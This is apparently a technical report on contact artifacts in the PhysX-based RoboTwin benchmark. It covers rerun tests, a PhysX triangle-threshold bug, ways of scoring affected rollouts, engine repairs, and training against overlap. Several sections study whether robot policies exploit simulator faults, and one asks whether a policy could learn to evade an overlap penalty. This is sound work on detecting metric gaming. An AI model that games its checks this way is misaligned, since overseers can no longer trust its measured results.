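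### Limiting one body for 0.3 seconds

A rerun is a replay with one simulation setting changed, and the timing of the change matters. Among LingBot-VA's failures with the can, a depenetration limit applied from the first step turned 19 of the 21 that had an artifact into successes, but it did the same for both failures without one. The heavier can had also turned those two into successes.

Zhou and colleagues' main test changes much less. The replay runs unmodified until 0.1 s before the first artifact. SimuGuard then limits the ejected object's depenetration speed to 1 m/s and restores the original value 0.2 s after the artifact begins. The recorded inputs continue throughout, and the benchmark's own success check scores the result. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* recommends this setting for bodies that a program creates in overlap.

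With a 1 m/s limit and a 4 ms step, the simulator can still remove an overlap below 4 mm in one step, so in theory the limit doesn't affect ordinary contacts.

To check this, the team matched 133 rollouts without an artifact to the flagged ones by task and outcome. In these controls, the limit applied to the first object the gripper touched, starting at that contact. The team fixed the plan in advance, and it also included other limits and two variants of the short form. One variant also limited the body that the object had touched, and the other kept the limit on only until the overlap had cleared. The table shows LingBot-VA's results on the five container tasks at 1 m/s.

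| Limit acts on | Failures that then pass | Successes that then fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ejected object, for 0.3 s | 21 of 40 | 10 of 19 |
| Ejected object and the body it touched | 23 of 40 | 10 of 19 |
| Ejected object, until the overlap clears | 19 of 40 | 11 of 19 |
| Every body, to the end of the rollout | 32 of 40 | 9 of 19 |
| Control rollouts, any short form | 0 of 4 | 0 of 93 |

No control outcome changed under any form or limit, on these tasks or elsewhere. For LingBot-VA's 106 successful controls, this means the true rate of changed outcomes is below 3.5% with 95% confidence. The seven failed controls provide much weaker evidence. Even if the limit turned 35% of ordinary failures into successes, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that all seven failed. The limit also acted during the grasp, while the artifacts occur at the container. A control that starts when the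 object first touches the container would match the artifacts better.

### What the flipped outcomes mean

The can task accounts for most of the flips:

| Task | Failures with an artifact | Then pass | Successes with an artifact | Then fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can in basket | 21 | 14 | 16 | 8 |
| Three bowls | 12 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Object in basket | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two bowls | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |
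| Bread in basket | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The short limit turned only two of the 12 three-bowl failures into successes, while applying the limit to every body until the end of the rollout turned seven. This is probably because stacked bowls produce one false contact after another. Eight of these rollouts contained 83 flagged events, about ten each, and a 0.3 s window covers only the first.

A flip is strong evidence only if an irrelevant change would not have produced it. Zhou and colleagues also tried other settings, switching each one on 0.1 s before the first artifact and leaving it on. Applying the limit to every body turned 18 of the 21 can failures into successes, and making the can ten times heavier did so for 14. Using more solver iterations did so for 12, even though the can's median peak speed was then 11.2 m/s, compared with 1.4 m/s under the limit. With the can still thrown out that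 fast, the extra iterations had hardly repaired the physics. They probably just sent the can somewhere else, sometimes back into the basket.

A rough calculation shows how much such luck could explain. On the can task, 16 of the 37 rollouts with an artifact succeeded, or 43%. If the short limit merely redrew each outcome at those odds, about 9 of the 21 failures would succeed and about 9 of the 16 successes would fail. With the limit, 14 failures succeeded, which is more than a redraw would produce, and 8 successes failed, which is about the same. A placebo rerun, with a tiny change to one recorded joint target shortly before the artifact, would measure the role of luck directly.

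Another weakness is that the inputs are recorded, so the robot repeats the old actions even though the object is in a different place after the switch. It may reach for a can that never left the basket or knock over one it would have avoided. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe the result as the sensitivity of the recorded execution to the change.

They also replayed each of the 21 can failures up to 1 s before the first artifact and then let LingBot-VA control the robot from there. It succeeded in 15 cases with the object's speed capped at 2 m/s and in 10 with unchanged physics. That difference could be chance (p = 0.18). The 10 successes with unchanged physics are more informative, because they show that slightly different actions from the same state were enough to avoid the failure in nearly half of the cases.

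### The scripted expert suffers the same ejections

RoboTwin's expert is a hand-written script, so it can't have learned to exploit the overlap. If the engine also ejects objects the expert handles, the artifact can occur without a learned exploit.

RoboTwin runs its expert on each seed before running the policy and skips the seed if the expert fails. During LingBot-VA's evaluation on the can task, it skipped 22 seeds. Zhou and colleagues found an artifact in 16 of the 22 failed expert runs, and 13 of those 16 (81%) passed when they applied the limit to every body until the end of the run. This is close to the 86% for LingBot-VA's failures on the task under the same limit.

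Those runs are all failures, so they can't show how often the expert meets an artifact. A separate test on 60 consecutive seeds per task gives better rates:

| Controller | Can task, runs with an artifact | Three-bowl task, runs with an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| LingBot-VA | 37 of 90 (41%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| HyVLA | 4 of 20 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

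HyVLA, a vision-language-action model, is below the expert on one task and above it on the other. LingBot-VA is above it on both. This is worth following up but is weak evidence of a learned habit. The gap on the can task could easily be chance, and the gap on the bowl task is borderline. The policies also ran only on seeds the expert had passed, while the expert's 60 seeds include its failures. A less precise policy may also leave more cans leaning against the wall without having learned to do so.

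The comparison is also limited because the policy may have learned from the expert. The expert failed on only 9 of its 60 can seeds, so at least 9 of its 51 successful runs contained an artifact. If LingBot-VA's RoboTwin training data came from this expert in the same engine, nearly a fifth or more of the successful can demonstrations would include one. The policy could then learn, without being rewarded for it, to copy placements that tend to trigger artifacts, and comparing it with the expert wouldn't reveal this.

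### A triangle test in PhysX 5.3.1

The false contacts come from GJK, the algorithm that measures the distance between two convex shapes. GJK subtracts points of one shape from points of the other and looks for the difference closest to zero. It keeps up to four of these differences as the corners of a small figure, such as a triangle, and replaces corners until it can get no closer. If a triangle is so thin that it is almost a line, its orientation is unreliable, and the code uses one of its edges instead.

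PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, treats a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

with lengths in metres. The length of the cross product ab × ac is twice the triangle's area, so the engine rejects every triangle smaller than about 173 mm², whatever its shape. A right triangle with two sides of 18 mm already fails. The number 2⁻²³ is the relative precision of a single-precision number, which makes sense as a limit on a ratio. Here the code compares it with a squared area, so small parts fail and large ones pass.

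Zhou and colleagues traced the can that left at 22 m/s to an error in PhysX, which the small pieces of a thin basket wall can trigger. PhysX rejected a triangle, its search for the closest points stopped making progress, and the algorithm took a branch meant for degenerate shapes. That branch returned points 26.95 mm apart, although the true gap was 21.1 mm, and skipped the check that would have discarded two pieces so far apart. A later stage then used the wrong face, which turned the gap into an overlap.

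In four can rollouts, the squared value at the start of the artifact was between 5.99 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.189 × 10⁻⁷. Two of these values were within about 1% of the threshold, so a slightly different pose would have passed the test. This fits the handover experiment, in which small changes in the policy's actions often avoided the failure.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². Zhou and colleagues tested this change in two ways:

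- They passed recorded poses to PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. With the old threshold, it returned all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the new one it returned none, while four real contacts kept their depth. Another change that 5.4.0 made to the same routine removed none of the four false contacts they tried it on.
- They changed only this constant in a copy of RoboTwin's physics library. The expert's runs with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on the three-bowl task. In 200 new HyVLA rollouts per engine, they fell from 30 to 0.

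This causal finding is about as clear as one can get in a simulator, but it doesn't extend to the GPU contact code that PhysX runs on RoboDojo. From one saved state, the GPU code reported a contact about 13 mm deep between a test tube and its rack, while the CPU code found no overlap. Zhou and colleagues haven't found the cause of that fault.

A policy could easily trigger the artifact, because a can resting against the wall may be enough. Learning to control the can's resulting motion would be much harder, since its direction and speed depend on which small pieces PhysX gets wrong.

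### Why these results don't show a learned exploit

Ten of LingBot-VA's successes depended on an artifact, so they meet one part of the definition of an exploit. There is little support for the other part, that the policy acquired the behaviour. In the short reruns, removing the artifact's force turned 21 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This is only moderate evidence that the artifact hurts the policy on balance, and no evidence that it helps.

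The recorded outcomes support the same conclusion more clearly. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 of 59 rollouts with an artifact and in 197 of 201 without one. New rollouts in the repaired engine also succeeded more often, whereas a policy that relied on the artifact should have done worse there.

The sticking of objects to open grippers on RoboLab doesn't look like an exploit either. Only 5 of the 179 flagged rollouts (about 3%) succeeded, compared with 18% of all rollouts by the same two policies. About half of the flags were false alarms, but nothing suggests that sticking helped the policies succeed.

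The RoboTwin results cover only faults that SimuGuard's rules can detect, so they provide no evidence about exploits without sudden motion, such as a grip that comes from overlap.

### A test for exploitation

Showing that a policy exploited the overlap would need evidence about its behaviour over many runs. The four measures below combine the methods above into one test. This combination is not an established protocol, and Zhou and colleagues did not run it.

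| Measure | An exploit predicts | LingBot-VA on RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Successes lost minus failures rescued in short reruns | above zero | 10 − 21 = −11 |
| Artifact rate compared with the expert's on the same seeds | higher | higher on two tasks, but on different seeds |
| Artifacts in repeated runs and across seeds | more than chance | close to chance on the can task |
| Artifact-dependent successes per placement during training | growth | unknown |

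The first measure can miss an exploit that works only in some situations. If an artifact helps a policy when the basket is on the left and hurts it when the basket is on the right, the total may be zero or negative. The evaluator should therefore also calculate the measure for groups of similar starting states. The rerun must also suit the artifact. A depenetration limit slows an ejection, but it would not weaken a grip that comes from overlap and might let the fingers sink deeper. For such a grip, the rerun should cap the finger motors at their real force.

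A policy with a higher overlap rate than the expert's may just be clumsy, and one with the same rate may have copied a habit of exploiting the overlap from the expert. The policy and the expert also both have to run on every seed, including those the benchmark would skip. Confirming a difference as small as 41% against 30% would take about 300 rollouts of each.

A contact sequence from a real demonstration, like the one Kim and colleagues use as a training reward in ConCent, would be a more independent reference. An evaluator could use it to look for contacts the real task never needed. The sequence lists which parts touch but not how deeply, so a finger that sinks into the correct face would still match.

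Recurrence is the easiest measure to misread, because the same can and the same thin wall will produce artifacts repeatedly under any controller. In LingBot-VA's three repetitions of the can task, 26 of the 37 seeds had an artifact at least once, and three had one in every repetition. If artifacts occurred at random in 41% of rollouts, we would expect one or two such seeds. The excess is too small to mean much, and each of the three seeds had both successes and failures. Evidence of exploitation would be a policy that keeps recreating the same artifact, with the same useful result, after the evaluator changes its starting position or sampled actions.

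Growth in the number of artifacts over training comes closest to measuring whether the policy acquired the behaviour. The evaluator runs saved versions of the policy on the same seeds and counts the artifacts, which are successes that fail in a short rerun. This count also rises when the policy simply reaches the basket more often. If it places the can in 10% of rollouts early in training and in 90% later, artifacts become nine times as common even if the risk per placement stays the same. Dividing by the number of placements corrects for this, but the resulting rate may still fall while the policy learns a narrow exploit, if the policy becomes gentler in other ways.

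The clearest test would be to train one copy of the policy in the faulty engine and another in a repaired one, with new demonstrations or rewards from each, and then test both copies in both engines. If the policy exploited the overlap, the first copy should succeed less often in the repaired engine than in the faulty one, while the second should not. Each engine would need several training runs, because two copies can differ by chance. Tang and colleagues ran a similar training comparison for IndustReal, but they varied the penalty for overlap within one engine. It is unclear whether anyone has applied all four measures, or this crossed design, to a single robot policy.

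## How should affected rollouts be scored, and how can the fault be removed?

LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of its 260 rollouts on RoboTwin's five container tasks, a success rate of 83.1%. But 59 of the 260 rollouts contained a contact artifact, and nobody can say for certain how those would have ended if the physics engine had worked correctly. An evaluator can keep the recorded outcomes of these rollouts, replace them, exclude the rollouts, or fix the engine and run the policy again. The policy's success rate ranges from 83% to 98% depending on the choice.

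### Scoring the same 260 rollouts

Let N be the number of rollouts, S the successes, A the rollouts with an artifact and S_A the successes among those. For LingBot-VA these are 260, 216, 59 and 19. If only the rollouts with an artifact could have ended differently, the success rate in a sound engine lies between

(S − S_A) / N = 197/260 = 75.8%

and

(S − S_A + A) / N = 256/260 = 98.5%

Zhou and colleagues compare four scores, each requiring one further assumption. The table also gives the results for HyVLA, which had an artifact in 10 of its 100 rollouts on these tasks.

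| Score | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | every rollout with an artifact would fail | 75.8% | 86.0% |
| Reported | every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | the policy would still have chosen the recorded actions | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | rollouts with an artifact are as hard as the rest | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New rollouts, limit always on | the limit changes nothing the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |
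| Upper bound | every rollout with an artifact would succeed | 98.5% | 96.0% |

The assumption behind the reported score is hard to defend. Engineers reviewed 40 flagged clips from the can task and judged that in 38 of them the robot had been acting sensibly just before the event.

The replay score uses the reruns with a 0.3 s depenetration limit, which turned 21 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. That gives (216 + 21 − 10)/260 = 87.3%. Zhou and colleagues prefer this score because it keeps the recorded actions and changes the physics of one body only briefly. However, the score depends on how the limit is applied, and LingBot-VA's ranged from 86.2% to 91.9% across the forms and speeds they tried.

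Exclusion drops all 59 affected rollouts and leaves 197 successes out of 201. If clumsy placements trigger more artifacts, exclusion removes a clumsy policy's worst rollouts and inflates its score. It also changes the mix of tasks, because 37 of the 59 rollouts come from the can task, but restoring the original mix only lowers the success rate from 98.0% to 97.8%.

The ranking of the two policies depends on how the affected rollouts are scored. HyVLA leads by seven points as reported but trails by two when those rollouts are excluded. The two policies' bounds overlap almost completely, so this evaluation can't establish which policy is better.

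### When the flags are unreliable

Excluding flagged rollouts is reliable only if the flags are accurate. On RoboLab, where only about a quarter of the flags were real artifacts, removing every flagged rollout raised π0.5's success rate from 28.1% to 29.9%, while the estimate after human review was 28.5%. Flagged rollouts succeeded less often than the rest (21.0% against 29.9%), so most of the increase came from discarding ordinary failures. False flags also widen the bounds on the success rate. π0.5's rate could be between 23.8% and 44.4% if every flag is counted, compared with 26.8% to 32.6% using the reviewed estimates.

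Corrections are also small for weak policies, because removing an artifact helps only if the policy would have succeeded without it. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 1.3% of its RoboDojo rollouts both before and after the correction. On MuJoCo, where artifacts are rare, excluding affected rollouts raised π0.5's success rate from 95.2% to 95.5% on LIBERO and XR-1's from 61.7% to 62.7% on RoboCasa. Over all 50 RoboTwin tasks, exclusion raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 90.8% to 93.0%.

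### A limit that stays on changes the task

Limiting depenetration velocity for the whole evaluation seems to be the simplest fix, because it requires one setting and reliably slows ejected objects. Zhou and colleagues reran both policies with a limit of 1 m/s throughout each rollout.

| Task | LingBot-VA, released | LingBot-VA, limit on | HyVLA, released | HyVLA, limit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
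| Can in basket | 67/90 | 81/90 | 16/20 | 16/20 |
| Three bowls | 16/20 | 20/20 | 18/20 | 20/20 |
| Two bowls | 19/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 | 20/20 |
| Bread in basket | 19/20 | 17/20 | 20/20 | 14/20 |
| Object in basket | 18/20 | 10/20 | 19/20 | 10/22 |

The limit helped with the bowls, but LingBot-VA's success rate on the object-in-basket task fell from 90% to 50%. HyVLA's fell about as far, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops. HyVLA's overall success rate of 78.4% is below the lower bound from its original rollouts, which suggests that the limit spoiled rollouts that had nothing wrong with them. Even with the limit, 7 of HyVLA's 102 rollouts still contained an artifact.

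Zhou and colleagues conclude that a permanent limit changes the task, but they do not trace how. The limit may make the engine separate the fingers from the object more slowly after a deep overlap, so the grasp settles differently. The short limit changed no outcomes in the control rollouts, but it acted for only 75 steps, and a RoboTwin rollout can have 25,000.

Changing the object can mislead in the same way. With a 100 g can instead of a 10 g one, LingBot-VA succeeded in 86 of 90 new rollouts (95.6%). But in the test without a robot, PhysX threw the heavy can about as often as the light one. A higher success rate after a change of settings is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone.

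### Repairing the engine

The false contacts in RoboTwin come from a size threshold in PhysX's collision detection, so the direct fix is to lower the threshold. Zhou and colleagues compared this fix with two other changes, using 20 new LingBot-VA rollouts on each of the five tasks.

| Engine | Successes of 100 | Rollouts with an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 89 | 12 |
| Contact offset of 1 mm instead of 10 mm | 95 | 6 |
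| Persistent contact manifold off | 97 | 3 |
| Smaller threshold | 98 | 0 |

With a smaller contact offset, PhysX generates contacts for fewer pairs of separated pieces, so it has fewer chances to report a gap as an overlap. This does little for nested bowls, whose pieces are closer together than any practical offset. Disabling the persistent contact manifold, PhysX's store of earlier contact results, makes PhysX use a different contact routine, which seems to cause trouble elsewhere. With the manifold disabled, RoboTwin skipped 37 seeds of a microwave-opening task because its scripted expert failed on them, compared with 20 in the released engine and 20 with the smaller threshold.

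LingBot-VA's gain from 89 to 98 successes could be due to chance. On the 83 seeds shared by both engines, it succeeded only in the repaired engine on eight and only in the released engine on two. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The evidence for HyVLA is stronger. Its successes rose from 179 to 196 in 200 further rollouts per engine, or from 269 to 290 out of 300 when its first 100 rollouts are included.

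The repair also caused no visible harm on 39 other tasks, where LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 rollouts in the repaired engine and 721 of 780 in the released one.

These numbers must come from new rollouts, because the threshold also affects ordinary contacts during the grasp. In four recorded can rollouts, the replay drifted from the recording after 3,500 to 5,300 steps, well before the artifact in one of them, which came near step 11,000. When Zhou and colleagues replayed all 260 recordings in the repaired engine, 34 of the 40 failures with an artifact succeeded, but 27 successes without an artifact failed. The total was 217 successes, one more than in the original evaluation, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would conclude that the repair made almost no difference.

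The new rollouts also help in choosing between the scores. In the repaired engine, LingBot-VA reached 98% and HyVLA 96.7%. These results are close to their exclusion scores (98.0% and 95.6%) and well above their replay scores (87.3% and 91.0%). The comparison is rough because LingBot-VA's new rollouts weight the five tasks equally, while 90 of the original 260 rollouts came from the can task. Still, replay probably corrected too little, since it repeats old actions and slows only the first artifact. Exclusion looks like the better estimate when the flags are as accurate as they were on the can task.

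Scores computed from old recordings cannot correct for seeds that the benchmark skipped. The expert completed 51 of 60 seeds for the can task in the released engine and 59 in the repaired one, so the repair restores starting states on which nobody had scored a policy.

The smaller threshold removes one source of false contacts but does not affect real overlaps. In the repaired engine, the light cube under a heavy one still shoots out at 63 m/s. HyVLA's one remaining artifact was a piece of bread that flew off another piece at 2.4 m/s, and the same thing happened with the scripted expert on that seed.

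PhysX has had the smaller threshold since version 5.4.0, but a benchmark gets it only if its simulator includes that version or a later one. SAPIEN 3.0.0 and 3.0.3, for example, still contain PhysX 5.3.1. Evaluators should therefore check which PhysX version their simulator package contains.

### Does the repair improve the ranking?

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether policy rankings from the repaired engine better match rankings from a real robot. They ran five models in both engines, then fine-tuned each model on 100 real demonstrations per task for a two-armed robot. Each model attempted three real tasks ten times each: stacking bowls, stacking blocks and putting objects into a basket.

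| Model | Real robot, of 30 | Repaired engine, of 100 | Released engine, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 98 | 89 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 98 | 86 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 95 | 82 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 94 | 90 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 71 | 60 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The released engine's ranking has a correlation of 0.40 with the real robot's ranking, and the repaired engine's has a correlation of 0.97.

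This result is encouraging but fragile. StarVLA comes last everywhere, so the result depends on the order of the other four models, and about one random order in twelve would match the robot's order as well as the repaired engine does. Those four are only four successes apart on the robot, too few to establish their real order. HyVLA moves the most, falling from first place to fourth. If its score in the repaired engine included all 300 rollouts, HyVLA would be third with 96.7%, and the correlation would drop to 0.87. That is still better than 0.40, but five models and three real tasks are too few to establish how much better.

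Excluding the flagged rollouts didn't change the ranking of models on RoboDojo. Zhou and colleagues compared eight models' simulated results on seven tasks with the real-robot results that RoboDojo publishes, and the correlation was 0.81 before and after the exclusion. Only 10 of the 416 flagged rollouts were successes, and the models' scores were mostly far apart. X-VLA succeeded in 15.8% of simulated rollouts but only 3.3% of real ones, and the exclusion did not narrow that gap. Nobody has yet repaired the GPU contact code that causes RoboDojo's false contacts, so it is unknown whether a repair would change the ranking.

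### Training against overlap

Repairing an engine after the evaluation comes too late for a policy that learned in the faulty one. Tang and colleagues addressed the problem during training. Their filter ignores rollouts more than 1 mm deep, and their weight multiplies a rollout's return (its total reward) by

w = 1 − tanh(d / ε)

where d is the deepest overlap in the rollout and ε is a length that sets how quickly the weight falls. If ε were 1 mm, a rollout with 0.5 mm of overlap would keep 54% of its return and one with 1 mm would keep 24%.

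In simulation, policies trained with both the filter and the weight reached 84.9 to 87.6% success, while those trained with only one or neither stayed below 40%.

The filter and the weight complement each other in principle. The filter's limit is nearly twice the clearance of IndustReal's holes, so it alone gives full credit to a peg that has sunk further into the wall than a real peg could move sideways. The weight alone still gives some credit to very deep overlaps. Neither this nor anything else in the comparison explains why each of them stays below 40% even when every success counts.

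Anyone who copies the weight should check the sign of the return, because multiplying a negative return by a number below one makes it less negative, which would reward the policy for sinking deeper.

On a real robot arm, the policies inserted 46 of 60 pegs (77%), 37 of 40 gear assemblies and 17 of 20 electrical connectors, which they had never seen in training. When the robot also had to find and pick up the parts, it inserted 80% of the pegs. The peg policy had succeeded in 88.6% of simulated trials, so most of its skill transferred. Nearly all incomplete insertions came from wedging, where a tilted peg jams against the walls, a problem that a simulator would tend to hide if it let pegs sink into the walls.

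The hardware results don't isolate the effect of the depth measure. Tang and colleagues tested only the complete system on the robot, and that system included a controller change that reduced positioning error. To measure the effect on real insertions, they would also have had to test a policy trained without the filter and weight.

### Rewarding contacts from a real demonstration

Kim and colleagues' ConCent method constrains the policy with contacts derived from one real demonstration, recorded with a depth camera, in which a robot puts a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole. The method represents each object's collision shape as a group of small spheres and adjusts their positions until the simulated block moves like the real one. It then replays the demonstration in the simulator and records which parts touch at each stage. During training, the policy earns more reward the closer it brings these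 parts together. The reward depends on the pair farthest apart, so the policy can't earn it by closing only the easy contacts.

Kim and colleagues tested the insertion on a real robot, with the same 20 starting positions for each variant:

| Collision shape | Reward | Real insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted to the demonstration | contact sequence | 16/20 |
| Adjusted to the demonstration | hand-designed | 10/20 |
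| Initial | contact sequence | 4/20 |
| Initial | hand-designed | 6/20 |

The full method clearly beats the version with neither component, but its lead over the hand-designed reward with adjusted shapes could be due to chance. The contact reward appears to help only when the collision shape is about right. Adjusting the shape reduced the simulated block's average distance from its recorded position from 13.1 mm to 9.1 mm, so the adjusted shape is still far from exact. Kim and colleagues didn't measure penetration, so the gain can't be attributed to less overlap. They also tested only one task and one type of gripper.

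To save computing time, ConCent gives the solver only the 78 of 512 spheres that touched something in the demonstration. If any other sphere gets too close to another object, the policy loses reward but the solver applies no force. With 256 simulated scenes in parallel, this ran about 1.3 times as fast as using all 512 spheres. With 512 or more scenes, using all the spheres exceeded the simulator's fixed limit on contacts, and training failed.

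This shortcut can hide penetration from an audit, because a sphere that the solver ignores can pass through an object without appearing in the engine's contact list. The evaluation should therefore turn on every collision shape, including any that were disabled during training. Another drawback is that the policy needs exact object positions, which a real robot doesn't have, so Kim and colleagues had to render realistic images of its simulated rollouts and train a camera-based policy on them.

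### Training where overlap is impossible

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built Midas, a robot simulator that prevents overlap altogether by using incremental potential contact, in which surfaces repel each other before they touch. They trained one policy in Midas and another in Bullet to lower a 35 mm-radius cylinder into a 40 mm-radius container. After about 20 rounds of training, the Midas policy succeeded in over 90% of tests and the Bullet policy in about 75%.

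The final positions reveal more than the success rates. The cylinder enters the container's wall if its centre is more than 5 mm from the container's axis. In 200 tests after further training, every successful insertion in Midas stayed within that limit, but 95% of the successful insertions in Bullet exceeded it, leaving the cylinder partly inside the wall.

Of the training experiments here, this one comes closest to showing a learned exploit. The Bullet policy learned its behaviour in an engine that allowed overlap, and nearly all its successes ended with objects overlapping. But Chen and colleagues didn't run that policy in Midas, and doing so would have shown whether its success depended on the overlap. The policy may just have been inaccurate, in a simulator where inaccurate motions could still succeed.

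With the cylinder widened to leave only 1 mm of clearance, the Midas policy succeeded in 85 of 100 tests and the Bullet policy in 2. Bullet surrounds shapes with a 1 mm margin, which would fill the gap and could make the task impossible, so this isn't a clean comparison of policies either.

Comparing Midas with Bullet may also help explain why objects stick to open grippers. In Bullet, a gripper finger passed through a cup's wall, which was about 2 mm thick, and the cup stayed on the gripper after it opened. In Midas, the same grip held the cup and released it normally. The sticking on RoboLab happened in PhysX and may have another cause, but the cup example shows that overlap can make an object stick.

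All this takes extra computing time. At every physics step, Midas solves an optimisation problem by Newton's method and checks each trial motion for collisions along its path. It also describes each rigid body with 12 variables instead of the usual six. Chen and colleagues give no running times, so it is hard to say how much time this adds. They compare training by the number of rounds, so it is unclear whether policies trained in Midas also learn faster per hour. They didn't test the policies on a real robot.

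### Can a policy learn to evade the depth measure?

A policy that loses reward for measured overlap can raise its reward by overlapping less or by overlapping where the measure doesn't detect it. IndustReal's measure, for example, can miss a corner that sinks in between two of its sample points. A measure that covers only overlap between the object and its container doesn't penalize the policy when the robot's fingers penetrate the object. Reinforcement learning can find such gaps by trial and error, because it makes motions that earn more reward more likely to be repeated.

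This is a serious objection to using the training measure as evidence that a policy is sound, but a weaker one to penalizing overlap in training, because even an imperfect penalty removes the easiest ways to gain from it. The usual response is to evaluate with a separate check that never affects the reward. For a peg, that check could sample different and denser points, use the original mesh instead of the collision shape, and cover all pairs of bodies near the task.

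Suppose training reduces the maximum depth from 2 mm to 0.4 mm by the training measure. If the separate check also falls to about 0.4 mm, the policy has probably learned to avoid overlap, but if the check stays near 2 mm, the policy has probably learned to overlap in ways the training measure misses.

A separate check can also fail. If both checks measure the distance to the nearest surface, both will underestimate how deep a peg is when it has gone halfway through a thin wall. If researchers use the separate check to choose among many saved versions of a policy, they will also favor versions whose faults it misses, though more slowly. They should reserve at least one check for the final evaluation.

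Testing on a real robot is the most independent check, because real parts can't overlap. IndustReal's 77% on real pegs is good evidence that its policy hadn't merely learned to hide overlap between sample points. A repaired engine, where one exists, is better than a penalty because it leaves the policy nothing to gain from that fault.

### What to publish beside the success rate

Zhou and colleagues recommend three steps for benchmarks: record the state at every physics step, publish the number of rollouts with an artifact and the success rate without them, and repair the engine if artifacts are frequent. Their own audit supplies most of what a fuller report would need. For LingBot-VA on the five container tasks, it would look like this:

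| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Engine | PhysX 5.3.1 in SAPIEN, 4 ms step |
| Successes as run | 216 of 260 |
| Rollouts with an artifact | 40 failures and 19 successes |
| Bounds | 75.8% to 98.5% |
| Success rate without those rollouts | 98.0% |
| New rollouts in the repaired engine | 98 of 100, against 89 as released |
| Seeds skipped because the expert failed | 105 |
| Correct flags, can task | 37 of 40 checked |
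| Missed artifacts that changed an outcome | at most 3 in 201 rollouts |
| Repeated runs, can task | 23, 24 and 20 successes of 30 |
| Depth and force in ordinary contacts | missing |

If a leaderboard has room for only one addition, it should be how many failures and how many successes had an artifact. Readers can use those two counts to calculate the bounds and the exclusion score, and to see when the correction is too small to matter.

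The bounds don't include sampling error. With 260 rollouts, a success rate of 83.1% has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way, even if every outcome is scored correctly. Repeating an evaluation also changes individual outcomes. Across 40 other RoboTwin tasks, two runs of LingBot-VA on the same 675 seeds had different results on 46 of them.

The missing row matters because SimuGuard could fail to detect a policy that crushes an object or holds it with fingers sunk into it. For each task, a benchmark should publish the distributions of maximum penetration depth and peak impulse per rollout, separately for successes and failures, with the step length and contact settings. It should also state whether either measure affected the policy's training reward.

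After repairing an engine, benchmark maintainers should give the engine a new version number and rerun older policies where their weights are available. Otherwise, a new policy could score nine points higher than an old one just because it ran in the repaired engine.
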